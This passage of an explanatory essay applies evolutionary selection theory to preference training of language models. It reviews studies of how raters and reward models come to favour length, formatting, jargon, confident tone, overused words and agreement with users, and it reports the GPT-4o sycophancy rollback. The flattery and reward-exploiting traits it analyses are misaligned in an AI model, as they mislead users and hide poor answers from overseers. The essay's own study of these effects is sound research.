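The criticism is relevant to language models because we could define a response's fitness after training as its new probability divided by its old one. The covariance formula would then be true of any trained model, even one whose probabilities had shifted by chance, so we couldn't use it to learn what the reward did. The theorem about training is predictive only because it defines fitness in advance, as exp(β r), and that definition is also the source of all its idealisations.

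### Separating direct from indirect selection

Calculating exactly how much a trait spreads doesn't show whether there was selection for it. In the example, length has a covariance of 0.15 with reward because accurate responses are usually long. But a reward model that gave 0.6 for length and nothing for accuracy would produce the same covariance. Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) note the same limitation in biology, where a trait's covariance with fitness doesn't distinguish selection on the trait itself from selection on traits correlated with it.

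The standard remedy comes from Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*. They proposed measuring several traits at once and fitting a multiple regression, which estimates how fitness changes with each trait while the other measured traits stay the same. The resulting coefficients measure direct selection, and the plain covariance measures the total. (Biologists write these coefficients as β, which has nothing to do with tilt strength, so they appear here as b.)

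The total for each trait is a sum of direct and indirect parts, as Holsinger (2017), in *Selection on multiple characters*, sets out. For our two traits, with reward in place of fitness, the equations are

Cov(accuracy, r) = b_accuracy × Var(accuracy) + b_length × Cov(accuracy, length)

Cov(length, r) = b_length × Var(length) + b_accuracy × Cov(accuracy, length)

The variance of a quantity is its covariance with itself, which is 0.25 for both traits. Their covariance with each other is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15. Accuracy has a covariance of 0.25 with reward, and length has one of 0.15. Putting these numbers in gives

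0.25 = 0.25 × b_accuracy + 0.15 × b_length

0.15 = 0.15 × b_accuracy + 0.25 × b_length

The only solution is b_accuracy = 1 and b_length = 0. A regression on length alone would give length a coefficient of 0.6, the difference between the average rewards of long and short responses. If the outcome is exp(β r)/Z instead of reward, the coefficients are 0.924 for accuracy and 0 for length. The rise in length is then 0.15 × 0.924 = 0.139, all of it indirect.

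We can check this by removing the correlation. If the base policy writes all four kinds of response equally often, the same reward still raises accuracy to 0.731, but length stays at 0.50.

In one of their examples, Lande and Arnold analyzed 94 bugs collected on the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm, of which 39 were alive. The survivors' thoraxes were on average 0.06 standard deviations smaller than those of the whole sample, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But the regression coefficient for thorax size was strongly positive, at 0.58. Holsinger explains that bugs with large thoraxes also tended to have large wings, which were strongly selected against. The observed difference is roughly the sum of 0.58 from the thorax itself, −0.53 from the wings and about −0.12 from two other body measurements. The covariance alone would have suggested that thorax size made little difference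 to survival.

### What the regression can miss

The method cannot separate the effects of two traits that always occur together. If the base policy wrote only accurate long responses and inaccurate short ones, both equations above would become 0.25 = 0.25 × b_accuracy + 0.25 × b_length. Coefficients of 1 and 0 would satisfy them, but so would 0 and 1, or 0.5 each. Observing more such responses would not help. If a few responses have one trait without the other, the equations have a single solution, but the estimate depends heavily on those few responses.

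Another problem is that the regression can only account for traits that somebody measured. CSHL Press' *Selection on Multiple Traits* gives the example of a 1977 drought that killed most of the finches on the Galápagos island of Daphne Major. All the measured traits increased among the survivors. Using the regression, researchers attributed this mainly to selection for heavier birds and deeper beaks, and found no evidence of selection on beak length. But some unmeasured trait could instead have helped these birds survive. The result was more credible because separate evidence showed that birds with deeper beaks could crack the large seeds left late in the drought.

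Measuring a trait badly causes a similar problem. Suppose the accuracy check on our four kinds of response is wrong one time in five, regardless of length. The measured accuracy then has a covariance of 0.15 with reward and 0.09 with length. Solving the equations again gives both traits a coefficient of 0.44, so length appears to be rewarded as much as accuracy. Length still has no effect on reward, but its coefficient is positive because it carries information about true accuracy that the faulty check missed. This is a serious problem for language models, because length is easy to count while accuracy often takes an expert to judge.

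The regression also assumes that each trait affects success directly, not through another trait in the regression. Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, calls this one causal model among many. In birds or insects, for example, body shape may affect survival only by changing how fast the animal feeds. A regression that includes both traits will then show an effect for feeding rate and none for body shape, even though body shape was a cause of survival.

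Our table of frequencies is consistent with several causal accounts. A correct explanation may take more words, so that accuracy produces length. The model may write both accurately and at length on subjects its training covered well. Or writing at length may help the model get the answer right, because it works through the problem as it writes. In this last case, making the model always write at length would raise its average reward from 0.5 to 0.8. Length would then cause reward through accuracy, so by Sober's definition there would be selection for length. The regression coefficient would still be 0, because a coefficient of 0 rules out only an effect of length that bypasses accuracy.

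Path analysis, which the geneticist Sewall Wright invented, handles such chains by dividing correlations among the paths in a causal diagram. Kingsolver and Schemske (1991) recommended it to biologists for finding the actual targets of selection. In the last story, the path from length to accuracy has a strength of 0.6 and the path from accuracy to reward has a strength of 1, so length has a total effect of 0.6 on reward. But the researcher must supply the arrows in the diagram, because the table of frequencies doesn't determine which way they point.

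Svensson concludes that statistics alone can't settle questions of causation, and that researchers should back up statistics with experiments where they can. For example, male long-tailed widowbirds with longer tails might win more mates only because healthy males both grow longer tails and attract more females. Malte Andersson tested this in 1982 by cutting and gluing tail feathers, and found that lengthening a male's tail increased his mating success. Sober recommends this kind of manipulation for telling causes from correlates, and it is much easier to do with texts than with birds.

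### Rewriting one trait at a time

An experimenter can test for selection for length by changing only a response's length and scoring it again. In our example, cutting a long accurate response to a short accurate one leaves its reward at 1, and padding a short inaccurate one leaves it at 0. Changing the length never affects the reward, while making an accurate response inaccurate always lowers it by 1. The test works even if the base policy never writes a short accurate response, because the experimenter can write one.

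Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, turned this into a statistical procedure for reward models. They define the effect of a trait as

average of [ r(x, y with the trait) − r(x, y without it) ]

where the two versions of y differ in nothing else. This average can conceal a lot. Raters might prefer a rambling answer after someone shortens it and a terse one after someone expands it. The effect of length would then be negative among long answers and positive among short ones, and could average to zero. Reber and colleagues therefore also calculate the effect separately for responses that originally had the trait and for those that lacked it, and found that the results can differ substantially.

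The harder problem is changing only the trait. A language model rewrites each response with instructions to alter nothing else, but it usually makes other changes too. GPT-4o, for instance, nearly always corrected typos. If those corrections add 0.3 to every rewrite's score, shortening a long response and lengthening a short one will both seem to raise the score by 0.3, even if length has no effect.

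Reber and colleagues solve this by rewriting each response twice. They turn a long response into a short one, turn that back into a long one, and compare the two rewrites while ignoring the original. Both rewrites have corrected spelling, so the correction doesn't affect the comparison. To test whether the rewriter's unintended changes matter in practice, they reversed the sentiment of responses from a public preference dataset and then reversed it back. If the rewriter had changed only sentiment, the second rewrite should have restored the original distribution of scores, but it didn't.

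Reber and colleagues prove that double rewriting gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The incidental changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must add to that of the other traits. Shortening and lengthening could easily violate the first assumption. If a rewriter drops a key fact when it shortens a response and restores it when it lengthens the response again, length looks valuable even though the fact caused the whole difference in score. Reber and colleagues don't claim that the assumptions always hold.

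Other researchers use different safeguards. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes subtracting the effect of a matched control rewrite when testing verbosity, emoji and exclamation marks. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from two responses with different scores and a proposed explanation of the difference, such as that the higher-scoring one gives a concrete example. It adds the feature to the lower-scoring response, removes it from the higher-scoring one, and treats the explanation as well supported only if the lower score rises and the higher one falls. General polishing by the rewriter would fail this test because it would raise both scores. But if adding an example also lengthens the response, and removing one shortens it, length could explain both results.

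Most explanations that look plausible fail the test. Across three reward models, only 35 to 38 per cent of GPT-4o's explanations passed in both directions. He and colleagues then used the test results to train smaller models to propose explanations, and the best of these had pass rates of 41 to 48 per cent. Some explanations may have failed because the rewrites were bad, but the low pass rates are still a good reason not to infer what a reward model favours just by comparing winners with losers.

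An edit can also change too little. In one of the film reviews that Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite, the reviewer calls the film the worst movie and says he gave it a 2 instead of a 1 out of kindness. The positive version changes "worst" to "best" but keeps the score of 2. A reader who marked this version down might be objecting to the contradiction rather than to the positive sentiment. With some traits, it may be impossible to hold everything else fixed and still have a text that anyone would write.

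Even a perfect rewrite changes only the length of a response, so, like the regression, it misses any benefit that length brings by helping the model reach the right answer. To measure that benefit, an experimenter would have to tell the model before it starts writing whether to give a long or short response, and let accuracy vary.

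## What human raters respond to

Few studies of human raters change one trait of a response and keep the rest the same. Most look for traits that the winning responses share in existing comparisons, sometimes with a regression to control for other traits. A few give raters new pairs of texts that differ in the trait of interest, but these pairs usually differ in other ways too. Most of the findings below therefore establish selection of a trait more firmly than selection for it.

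### Agreement and accuracy

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether raters reward sycophancy. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human comparisons from Anthropic. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then used logistic regression to predict the rater's choice from all 23 features at once. This regression has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula, with a weighted sum of the differences in features replacing the difference between the two scores.

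The regression correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of choices on pairs it had not been fitted to, and a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data predicted about 72 per cent. With the other features held fixed, raters were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's beliefs, and also if it was truthful. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though its rank depended on how Sharma and colleagues set up the analysis.

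This is a direct association after statistical controls, and its reliability depends on how well GPT-4 judged the truth. Users are often right, so responses that agree with them are often accurate. If GPT-4 missed errors that raters noticed, agreement could get a misleading weight, as length did in the previous section when the accuracy check was faulty.

Sharma and colleagues also ran an experiment with 266 misconceptions. They wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Five crowd workers, without internet access, then chose between a response that corrected the user, with an explanation, and one that agreed. To make the agreeing responses persuasive, the researchers sampled 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that a preference model scored highest. The workers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise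 as false.

The experiment deliberately varied whether responses agreed with the user, but every agreeing response was false and every correcting response was true. A rater who chose the agreeing response may have liked its deference to the user or may have believed it. A cleaner experiment would keep both responses the same and use two versions of the prompt, one in which the user states the false belief and one in which the user expresses no opinion. Each response's accuracy would be the same in both versions, so any change in the raters' choices would be due to agreement.

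The experiment is somewhat encouraging about accuracy, because raters favoured true responses over false ones selected for persuasiveness. But they may have done so either by checking the claims or by noticing which response gave a better explanation. A later section discusses this difference.

### Length and layout

The researchers in that study thought of the 23 features in advance. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead found features automatically in seven collections of human preferences, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding. They trained a small network called a sparse autoencoder to describe the difference between two responses using about four of 32 learned features. A language model then described each feature in plain English, based on examples.

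Movva and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning, with the difference in word count held fixed. On LMArena, a public website where visitors put a question to two models and vote for the better answer, headings, lists and bold type raised the win rate by 19 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, writing paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 points. When the researchers left out the control for length, features resembling length also emerged as preferences.

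However, each regression controlled only for length, not for the other features. If the stronger models on LMArena also use more headings, then headings will predict wins even if no visitor cares about them. Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure that their features cause anyone's choice. They also compared the features with the reasons some raters had written for their choices. About 60 per cent of these explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair, against 33 per cent for random inactive features. This is some evidence that raters noticed the features, though people are not very good at explaining their own choices.

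LMArena has its own way of dealing with the confusion between strong models and attractive layout, which it calls style control. The ordinary leaderboard gives each model a single strength s and fits the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes. Style control adds terms for length and formatting:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[s_A − s_B + γ₁ × (difference in length) + γ₂ × (difference in formatting)]))

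The fit estimates the strengths and the style weights γ together. Suppose model A wins 60 per cent of its contests with B, which corresponds to a lead of about 0.4 in the exponent. If A's answers are more heavily formatted, and votes on many other models show that this difference in formatting adds 0.4 to the exponent, style control rates A and B as equally strong.

The method therefore separates the effect of layout from the effect of which model wrote the answer, as long as each model's style varies enough. It can't separate length from whatever else varies with length within one model's answers. A model may write more when it has more to say, and raters who like the extra content will then appear to like the extra words. Also, if headings help readers find what they need, formatting causes an answer to win by making it more useful, and correcting for formatting removes some of the credit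 for that usefulness.

The Community Alignment dataset identifies its raters by number, so Movva and colleagues could estimate how each feature affected individual raters' choices. The preference for lists over paragraphs varied more between raters than any other. Raters strongly favoured lists overall, but an estimated 18 per cent preferred paragraphs. An experimenter could test the effect of layout directly by presenting the same words once as a list and once as prose, so that almost nothing else differed.

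### Confidence

The evidence on confident tone is less consistent. Movva and colleagues report that in HH-RLHF, responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question won 14 points less often. On Reddit, definitive and unqualified answers won 8 points more often. But in PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with models about contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, responses that asserted definitive opinions won 8 points less often, and responses that refused to express any opinion on controversial topics won 14 points less often.

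The results are inconsistent partly because these features combine tone with other things. The HH-RLHF feature covers both sounding unsure and failing to answer, so raters who wanted an answer but didn't care how confident it sounded would produce the same negative effect. In PRISM, raters disliked both firm opinions and refusals to discuss opinions, but liked responses with a neutral tone. They seem to have wanted the model to engage with the question without taking sides.

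Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo came closer to an experiment in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024). They had language models write more and less assertive responses, and found that assertiveness distorted how many factual errors raters reported. So confidence can affect a rater's judgement, at least by making errors harder to notice. Even if the raters were trying to reward accuracy, this is selection for a confident tone in Sober's sense, because the tone causes the response to succeed.

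### Familiar wording

A preference for familiar text would be harder for a rater to notice, let alone report. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before, and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, proposed that this affects preference data, and wrote the reward as

r(x, y) = true usefulness of y + α × log π₀(y | x) + noise

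where π₀ is the base policy. A language model trained on a huge amount of text gives high probability to typical text, so log π₀ serves as a measure of typicality. If α is positive, raters reward typical responses beyond what their usefulness deserves.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and found that the more typical response tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another.

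This is again a statistical control rather than a manipulation, and correctness is only one of the things that should be held fixed. A confusing or badly organised response is likely to be less typical and less helpful, even if every statement in it is correct. Two responses with the same correctness rating may also differ in how correct they are. To test the effect of typicality itself, an experimenter would have to put the same content into more and less predictable words without making it harder to understand. That may not be entirely possible, because people are supposed to like typical text partly because it is easy to process.

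If raters do reward typicality, the consequence for the policy is easy to calculate. Putting this reward into the exact solution for the trained policy gives

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1 + αβ) × exp(β × true usefulness of y)

where β is the tilt strength and the symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Among equally useful responses, training raises the base policy's probabilities to a power greater than one. Take two equally good jokes, one of which the base policy tells four times as often as the other. If αβ is 1, the ratio of 4 to 1 becomes 16 to 1, and the common joke's share rises from 80 to 94 per cent. Zhang and colleagues use this to explain why a trained model asked repeatedly for a joke about coffee may tell the same one every time. (The measured values of α shouldn't go straight into this formula, because they come from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability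 of the whole response.)

### The overused words

Since the arrival of ChatGPT, readers have complained that language models overuse certain words, most notoriously "delve". A preference for typical text doesn't obviously explain this, because many of the words are rare in isolation. The words are good candidates for hitchhiking traits, since raters may have liked polished, fluent responses that happened to contain more of them. Raters may also have liked the words themselves.

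Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, began by identifying words that become more common after training. They gave the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts, all from 2020, to two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one before and one after instruction and preference training, and had each version continue the text. The trained version used the verb "underscore" 125 times per million words, compared with about 4 times for the base version. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51 per million. Nearly all the words that became significantly more common after training were also more common in the trained version's text than in the real second halves of the abstracts.

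This comparison shows what changed between the two versions, but not why, so Juzek and Ward tested whether people prefer text with these words. They had the trained version of Llama write hundreds of short abstracts from the same keywords, and scored each abstract by how many of the overused words it contained. After removing any abstract with "delve" or another notorious word that might have made readers suspicious, they chose 30 pairs with nearly equal lengths and very different scores.

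The study recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where technology companies often hire raters, and kept 4,039 judgements after excluding careless participants. Participants preferred the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4 per cent of the time. The difference was statistically significant in a chi-square test (p < 0.01), but the test assumes that the judgements are independent. They may not be, because each participant judged up to 20 pairs and each pair received about 135 judgements.

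A second analysis, which allows for differences between participants and between pairs, gave the same estimate of 0.524. Juzek and Ward report it as highly significant, with a z-value of 33.2. But this z-value measures the estimate's distance from zero, and the comparison should be with 0.5, because people with no preference would choose the wordier variant half the time. The reported figures imply a standard error of about 0.016, so the estimate is only one and a half standard errors above 0.5, which is weak evidence of any preference.

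Even if the preference is real, raters may not be responding to the words themselves. The two abstracts in a pair came from separate runs of the model, so they can also differ in sentence structure, emphasis and how well they read. Juzek and Ward saw no clear pattern of such differences when they read the pairs, but say they can't rule one out. The results also didn't always favour the overused words. When the high-scoring abstract contained "nuanced", raters preferred it only 46.6 per cent of the time, compared with 54.5 per cent in the other pairs. The researchers noticed this only afterwards, and suggest that the word may have stood out and put readers off.

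In their earlier study, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), participants instead slightly preferred abstracts without the overused words, apparently because of the items in which "delve" appeared at the start. By then "delve" had become known as a sign of machine writing, and a word's reputation can change how raters judge it. A word that helped a response win in 2022 may therefore have counted against it two years later.

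The preference is also small compared with the change it is meant to explain. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a win rate of 52.4 per cent corresponds to a difference in reward of about 0.1. With a tilt strength of 1, the exact solution makes the high-scoring kind of abstract 10 per cent more common relative to the low-scoring kind. With a tilt strength of 10, it becomes 2.6 times as common. "Underscore" became 29 times as common, which would require a tilt strength of about 35, assuming that the whole difference in reward between the two abstracts is attributed to that one word.

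This calculation is rough, since Meta's raters may have had stronger preferences than the participants, and actual training departs from the exact solution. But it suggests that a direct preference for the words, at the strength Juzek and Ward measured, is not enough to explain the change by itself. The words may have become more common mostly because they tended to appear in responses that raters liked for other reasons, or because the network's shared weights made a whole style of writing more common. Some of the change may not come from human preferences, since the trained version of Llama had also been through instruction training and other adjustments.

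The direct test would be to replace "underscores" with "shows" in one abstract, change nothing else, and ask raters which version they prefer. With 10,000 independent ratings, an effect of one percentage point would be only just detectable, because the standard error is half a point. If raters preferred the version with "underscores", there would be selection for the word, because it would have caused their choice. This would be true even if they were trying to find the better abstract and used such words as a sign of quality, as Juzek and Ward suggest hurried raters do.

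### Different raters, different winners

The effects that Movva and colleagues measured differ greatly between datasets.

| Dataset | Trait of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Community Alignment | is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 |
| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | −34 |
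| Reddit | uses informal language or slang | +7 |

The first two rows suggest opposite attitudes to refusing harmful requests. The LMArena pairs in which this feature was strongest often contained a proper refusal of a toxic request and an unsafe answer, and visitors overwhelmingly voted for the unsafe one. In HH-RLHF, raters preferred the model to decline.

Movva and colleagues compared the datasets more directly by having a language model look for the same traits in 10,000 examples from each. Raters on Reddit and LMArena tended to prefer responses with flippant jokes, while those in HH-RLHF tended to reject them. LMArena's raters also favored an informal tone, which was the trait PRISM's raters disliked most. Developers often combine several such datasets, so a reward model may learn from raters whose preferences conflict.

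These differences don't all come from the raters, because the datasets also contain different prompts and responses. In Community Alignment, for example, sustainability had a negative effect, probably because raters were penalising irrelevance, which was correlated with sustainability in this set of responses. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that the prompts had nothing to do with sustainability. Hostility to environmental causes is a less likely explanation, since three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Responses that mentioned sustainability were selected against, but the selection was probably for relevance, not for leaving sustainability out.

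The available responses also limit what raters can express. PRISM's responses come from 21 models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question at all. Community Alignment's responses come from one model instructed to produce answers reflecting diverse values, so they differ more in what they recommend. Finding out how much of the difference comes from the raters would require giving both groups the same pairs of responses.

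### When the rater wrote the prompt

Some raters judge answers to their own questions, while others judge answers to someone else's. This difference may matter especially for sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models become more sycophantic when trained on ratings from people who asked the questions themselves.

A rater might prefer a response that agrees with a user's false belief for two reasons. The rater may find it kinder or more supportive, even without sharing the belief, or may share the belief and prefer the response that seems correct. The second reason is much stronger when the rater wrote the prompt, because the rater is then the person who expressed the belief.

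The choice of raters could change which response wins, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose one person in five holds a certain misconception. People who hold it choose the response that agrees with it 80 per cent of the time, and everyone else chooses that response 30 per cent of the time. If independent raters judge the answers to a user who holds the misconception, the agreeing response wins 40 per cent of the time (0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 30). If the users who hold the misconception judge the answers themselves, it wins 80 per cent of the time, although nobody's preferences have changed.

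In this example, raters favour responses that agree with their own beliefs rather than with the user's. These two preferences can lead to different choices when the rater is someone else, but not when the rater is the user, so people's ratings of answers to their own questions can't show which preference they have. An experimenter could separate the two by recruiting independent raters who hold the same misconception as the user. If these raters choose the agreeing response as often as the user does, shared belief is enough to explain the choice. If the user chooses it more often, being agreed with in person also has an effect.

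Shapira and colleagues' experiments score responses with reward models, so they do not test the conjecture. The two studies by Sharma and colleagues happen to fit it. Raters for HH-RLHF held the conversations themselves, and their choices favoured responses that matched the user's beliefs. The crowd workers who judged responses to the 266 misconceptions were not the users who held them, and they usually preferred the correction. But the two studies also used different prompts, responses and methods of analysis, so comparing them is a weak test of the conjecture.

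Practitioners also haven't settled whether the same person should write the prompt and rate the answers. Lambert's *Preference Data* traces the question to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and points out that the two jobs are hard to separate in a conversation with several turns. The person writing the prompts has to reply to the chosen response before the next pair can appear, so somebody else would need to rate in real time.

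In consumer products, the same user usually asks the question and rates the answer. A thumbs-up in ChatGPT rates a single answer rather than comparing two. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, after users complained that it had become flattering and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI published one explanation that month and a longer one in May. Shapira and colleagues cite the company's reports as attributing the problem to too much weight on short-term preference signals. In May, OpenAI said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

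We would expect this if the conjecture is right, since the new signal came from people judging answers to their own questions. But the update made several changes at once, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that added only the thumbs ratings. We also can't tell from the episode whether users rewarded agreement because they liked it, because they believed what they read, or because agreeable answers were pleasant in other ways. The people who complained were users too, and someone can give a compliment a thumbs up but still object, after a week of compliments, to a model that compliments everyone.

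## How a reward model can favour what raters did not

A reward model may give higher scores to responses with a trait that never influenced the raters. The trait merely accompanied the responses that raters approved, but it now causes responses to score well with the reward model. The raters' choices involved selection of the trait but not selection for it, while the reward model's scores involve both. A claim that training selected for a trait is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the raters or the reward model did the selecting.

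### How a carried trait becomes a cause of reward

In the example from the section on measurement, raters approve of accurate responses and don't care about length, but accurate responses are usually long. Suppose a reward model trained on these raters' choices gives half a point for accuracy and half a point for length. With a tilt strength of 1, the exact solution gives these results:

| Response | Before | After, rewarding accuracy only | After, with the learned reward |
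|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, long | 0.40 | 0.585 | 0.598 |
| Accurate, short | 0.10 | 0.146 | 0.091 |
| Inaccurate, long | 0.10 | 0.054 | 0.091 |
| Inaccurate, short | 0.40 | 0.215 | 0.220 |

The learned reward raises the shares of accurate responses and of long responses from 0.50 to 0.689. The raters' own criterion would have raised the share of accurate responses more, to 0.731, and the share of long ones less, to 0.639. Under the learned reward, short accurate responses become slightly rarer than before training, although the raters approved of every one.

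Length now meets Sober's test for a cause of reward. Padding a short inaccurate response with empty sentences raises its reward from 0 to 0.5, although no rater would like it any better.

The effect is clearest on questions that the model can't answer. If every response to a prompt is wrong and 50 per cent are long, a reward for accuracy alone leaves that proportion unchanged, but the learned reward raises it to 62 per cent.

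### Why fitting can reward a cue

Length is a good predictor of these raters' choices. Two responses drawn at random from the base policy differ in accuracy half the time. In those pairs, the accurate response is longer 64 per cent of the time, equally long 32 per cent of the time, and shorter 4 per cent of the time. A reward model that used only length, and chose at random when the lengths were equal, would therefore agree with the raters on 80 per cent of the pairs that differ in accuracy.

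If the reward model can recognise accuracy, fitting it to enough comparisons should still show that length doesn't matter, because raters choose at random between a long accurate response and a short accurate one. If it often fails to recognise accuracy, rewarding length improves its predictions, much as in the regression with the faulty accuracy check. This becomes a problem when developers train a policy to maximise the model's reward, because the policy can add length without adding accuracy.

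Shapira and colleagues worked out what a reward model would learn under ideal conditions. They assumed unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can assign any score to any response, and raters whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. If P is the probability that raters prefer a response agreeing with the user to one correcting the user, then

average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting = average of log[P / (1 − P)]

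The average on the right measures how strongly raters favour agreement, across pairs of one agreeing and one correcting response. Under these conditions, the reward model favours agreement on average only if the raters favoured it by this measure.

A trait can win most comparisons and still get a lower average reward. Suppose all correcting responses are equally good. Seven in ten agreeing responses beat them 80 per cent of the time, and the other three in ten, which grovel, win only 2 per cent of the time. Raters then choose the agreeing response in 57 per cent of comparisons. But the reward model must score the grovelling responses very low to match their near-certain losses, so the average reward for agreeing is about 0.2 lower than for correcting.

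Fitting the reward model can also reverse a preference when no set of scores reproduces the raters' choices. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with four responses in which the average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32, but the best-fitting scores are 0.07 lower for agreement than for correction.

### Comparing reward models with people

To find out whether a reward model favours a trait that people don't, researchers can have both judge the same pairs of answers. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each trait, they took answers to 100 questions and had GPT-4o exaggerate the trait, using the double-rewriting method described earlier. Three people judged each pair, and four reward models scored it. Two of the reward models were built on Google's Gemma models and two on Meta's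 Llama models, and all four were trained on Skywork, a public collection of preferences.

On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 per cent of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time. Averaged across the five traits, the correlation between having more of a trait and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

Jargon comes closest to the pattern in our example. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the training data, raters preferred the response with jargon 54.4 per cent of the time when only one response contained it. In responses rewritten to isolate jargon, it correlated less with human choices than in the training data, but the reward models still favoured it. A plausible explanation is that jargon accompanied something the original raters liked, such as expert detail, and the reward models learned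 to reward the jargon itself. But different people judged the rewrites, and Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that a trait may be more noticeable when little else differs.

For lists, by contrast, people and reward models mostly agreed. Both strongly preferred lists in the rewritten pairs, disagreeing on only about 15 per cent of those pairs, and the training data favoured the response with a list 65.5 per cent of the time. So list formatting probably led both to favour a response, and here the reward models had learned a real human preference.

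For sycophancy, the reward models chose the exaggerated version about as often as people did. Language models acting as judges chose it 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people. But the sample rewrite praises the user for an "insightful question" about exercise and doesn't endorse a false belief, so this part of the experiment may measure flattery more than sycophancy.

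The evidence that reward models favour longer answers is weaker than commonly thought. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' sample rewrite, the longer answer also specifies thirty minutes of daily exercise and mentions cortisol, so it is more informative and more technical as well as longer. Even so, the models preferred the longer versions only 60.1 per cent of the time. Reber and colleagues suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be mostly an artefact of comparing the average scores of long and short responses.

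They first tested their method on whether a film review begins with a vowel, a trait that should have no effect on its score. They added typos only to the reviews that began with a vowel. Comparing average scores then made an initial vowel seem to lower the score, and the apparent effect grew as they added more typos. Comparing each review with a single rewrite had the same problem, because GPT-4o corrected the typos. Double rewriting correctly estimated an effect near zero however many typos they added.

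When Reber and colleagues applied both methods to leading reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects for length than double rewriting did. This difference matters when trying to correct a reward model. The company NCSOFT had designed one of the models to remove several supposed biases of an earlier reward model, including one towards length. By the double-rewriting estimate, the new model had improved less on length than the simple comparison suggested, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

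### When the user is wrong

Shapira and colleagues measured whether reward models favour agreement when a user is mistaken. They added a sign of what the user believed to factual questions. In some prompts the user suggested an answer while admitting uncertainty, and in others the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when instructed to support the user's position and 64 when instructed to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored all the responses.

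The agreeing responses had the higher average score on about 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The proportion was slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer.

They then tested whether this gap in average reward predicts the effect of optimisation. They divided the prompts by which kind of response had scored higher, and used best-of-N sampling with a different language model, which was given no special instruction. Choosing the best of a larger number of samples made the final response agree with the user more often on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others.

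We would expect this from the covariance theorem, because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the winning responses. But the gap was measured on responses that one model was instructed to write, and it still predicted which way another model's ordinary responses would change. That makes the measurement useful as a warning before training.

The two instructions may have changed more than whether the model agreed, so the experiment doesn't establish that agreement itself raised the scores. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for length or sentiment, and supportive responses may have scored higher because they sounded more encouraging. Rewriting each response to reverse only its verdict would better test selection for agreement.

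No people judged these pairs, so we also can't tell whether the reward models' preference came from raters or arose in fitting. A small reward model may be unable to identify the right answer, in which case it can only score the tone. But the three models favoured agreement on a similar proportion of prompts despite their different sizes, which is some evidence that this isn't the whole explanation.

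### Preferences from pretraining

In the cases so far, the reward model picked up traits that went with success in its training data, but it can also favour traits with no obvious connection to the comparisons. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) reported an early example in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They first found that three public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences all gave higher average scores to left-leaning political statements than to right-leaning ones. This could have come from the raters' politics, so they trained new reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones.

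They used four datasets, covering scientific facts, facts about entities in Wikipedia, common misconceptions and obvious everyday facts. On each dataset they trained reward models from three sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with publicly documented pretraining data. They then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. The left-leaning statements had the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, and larger models usually had a stronger lean.

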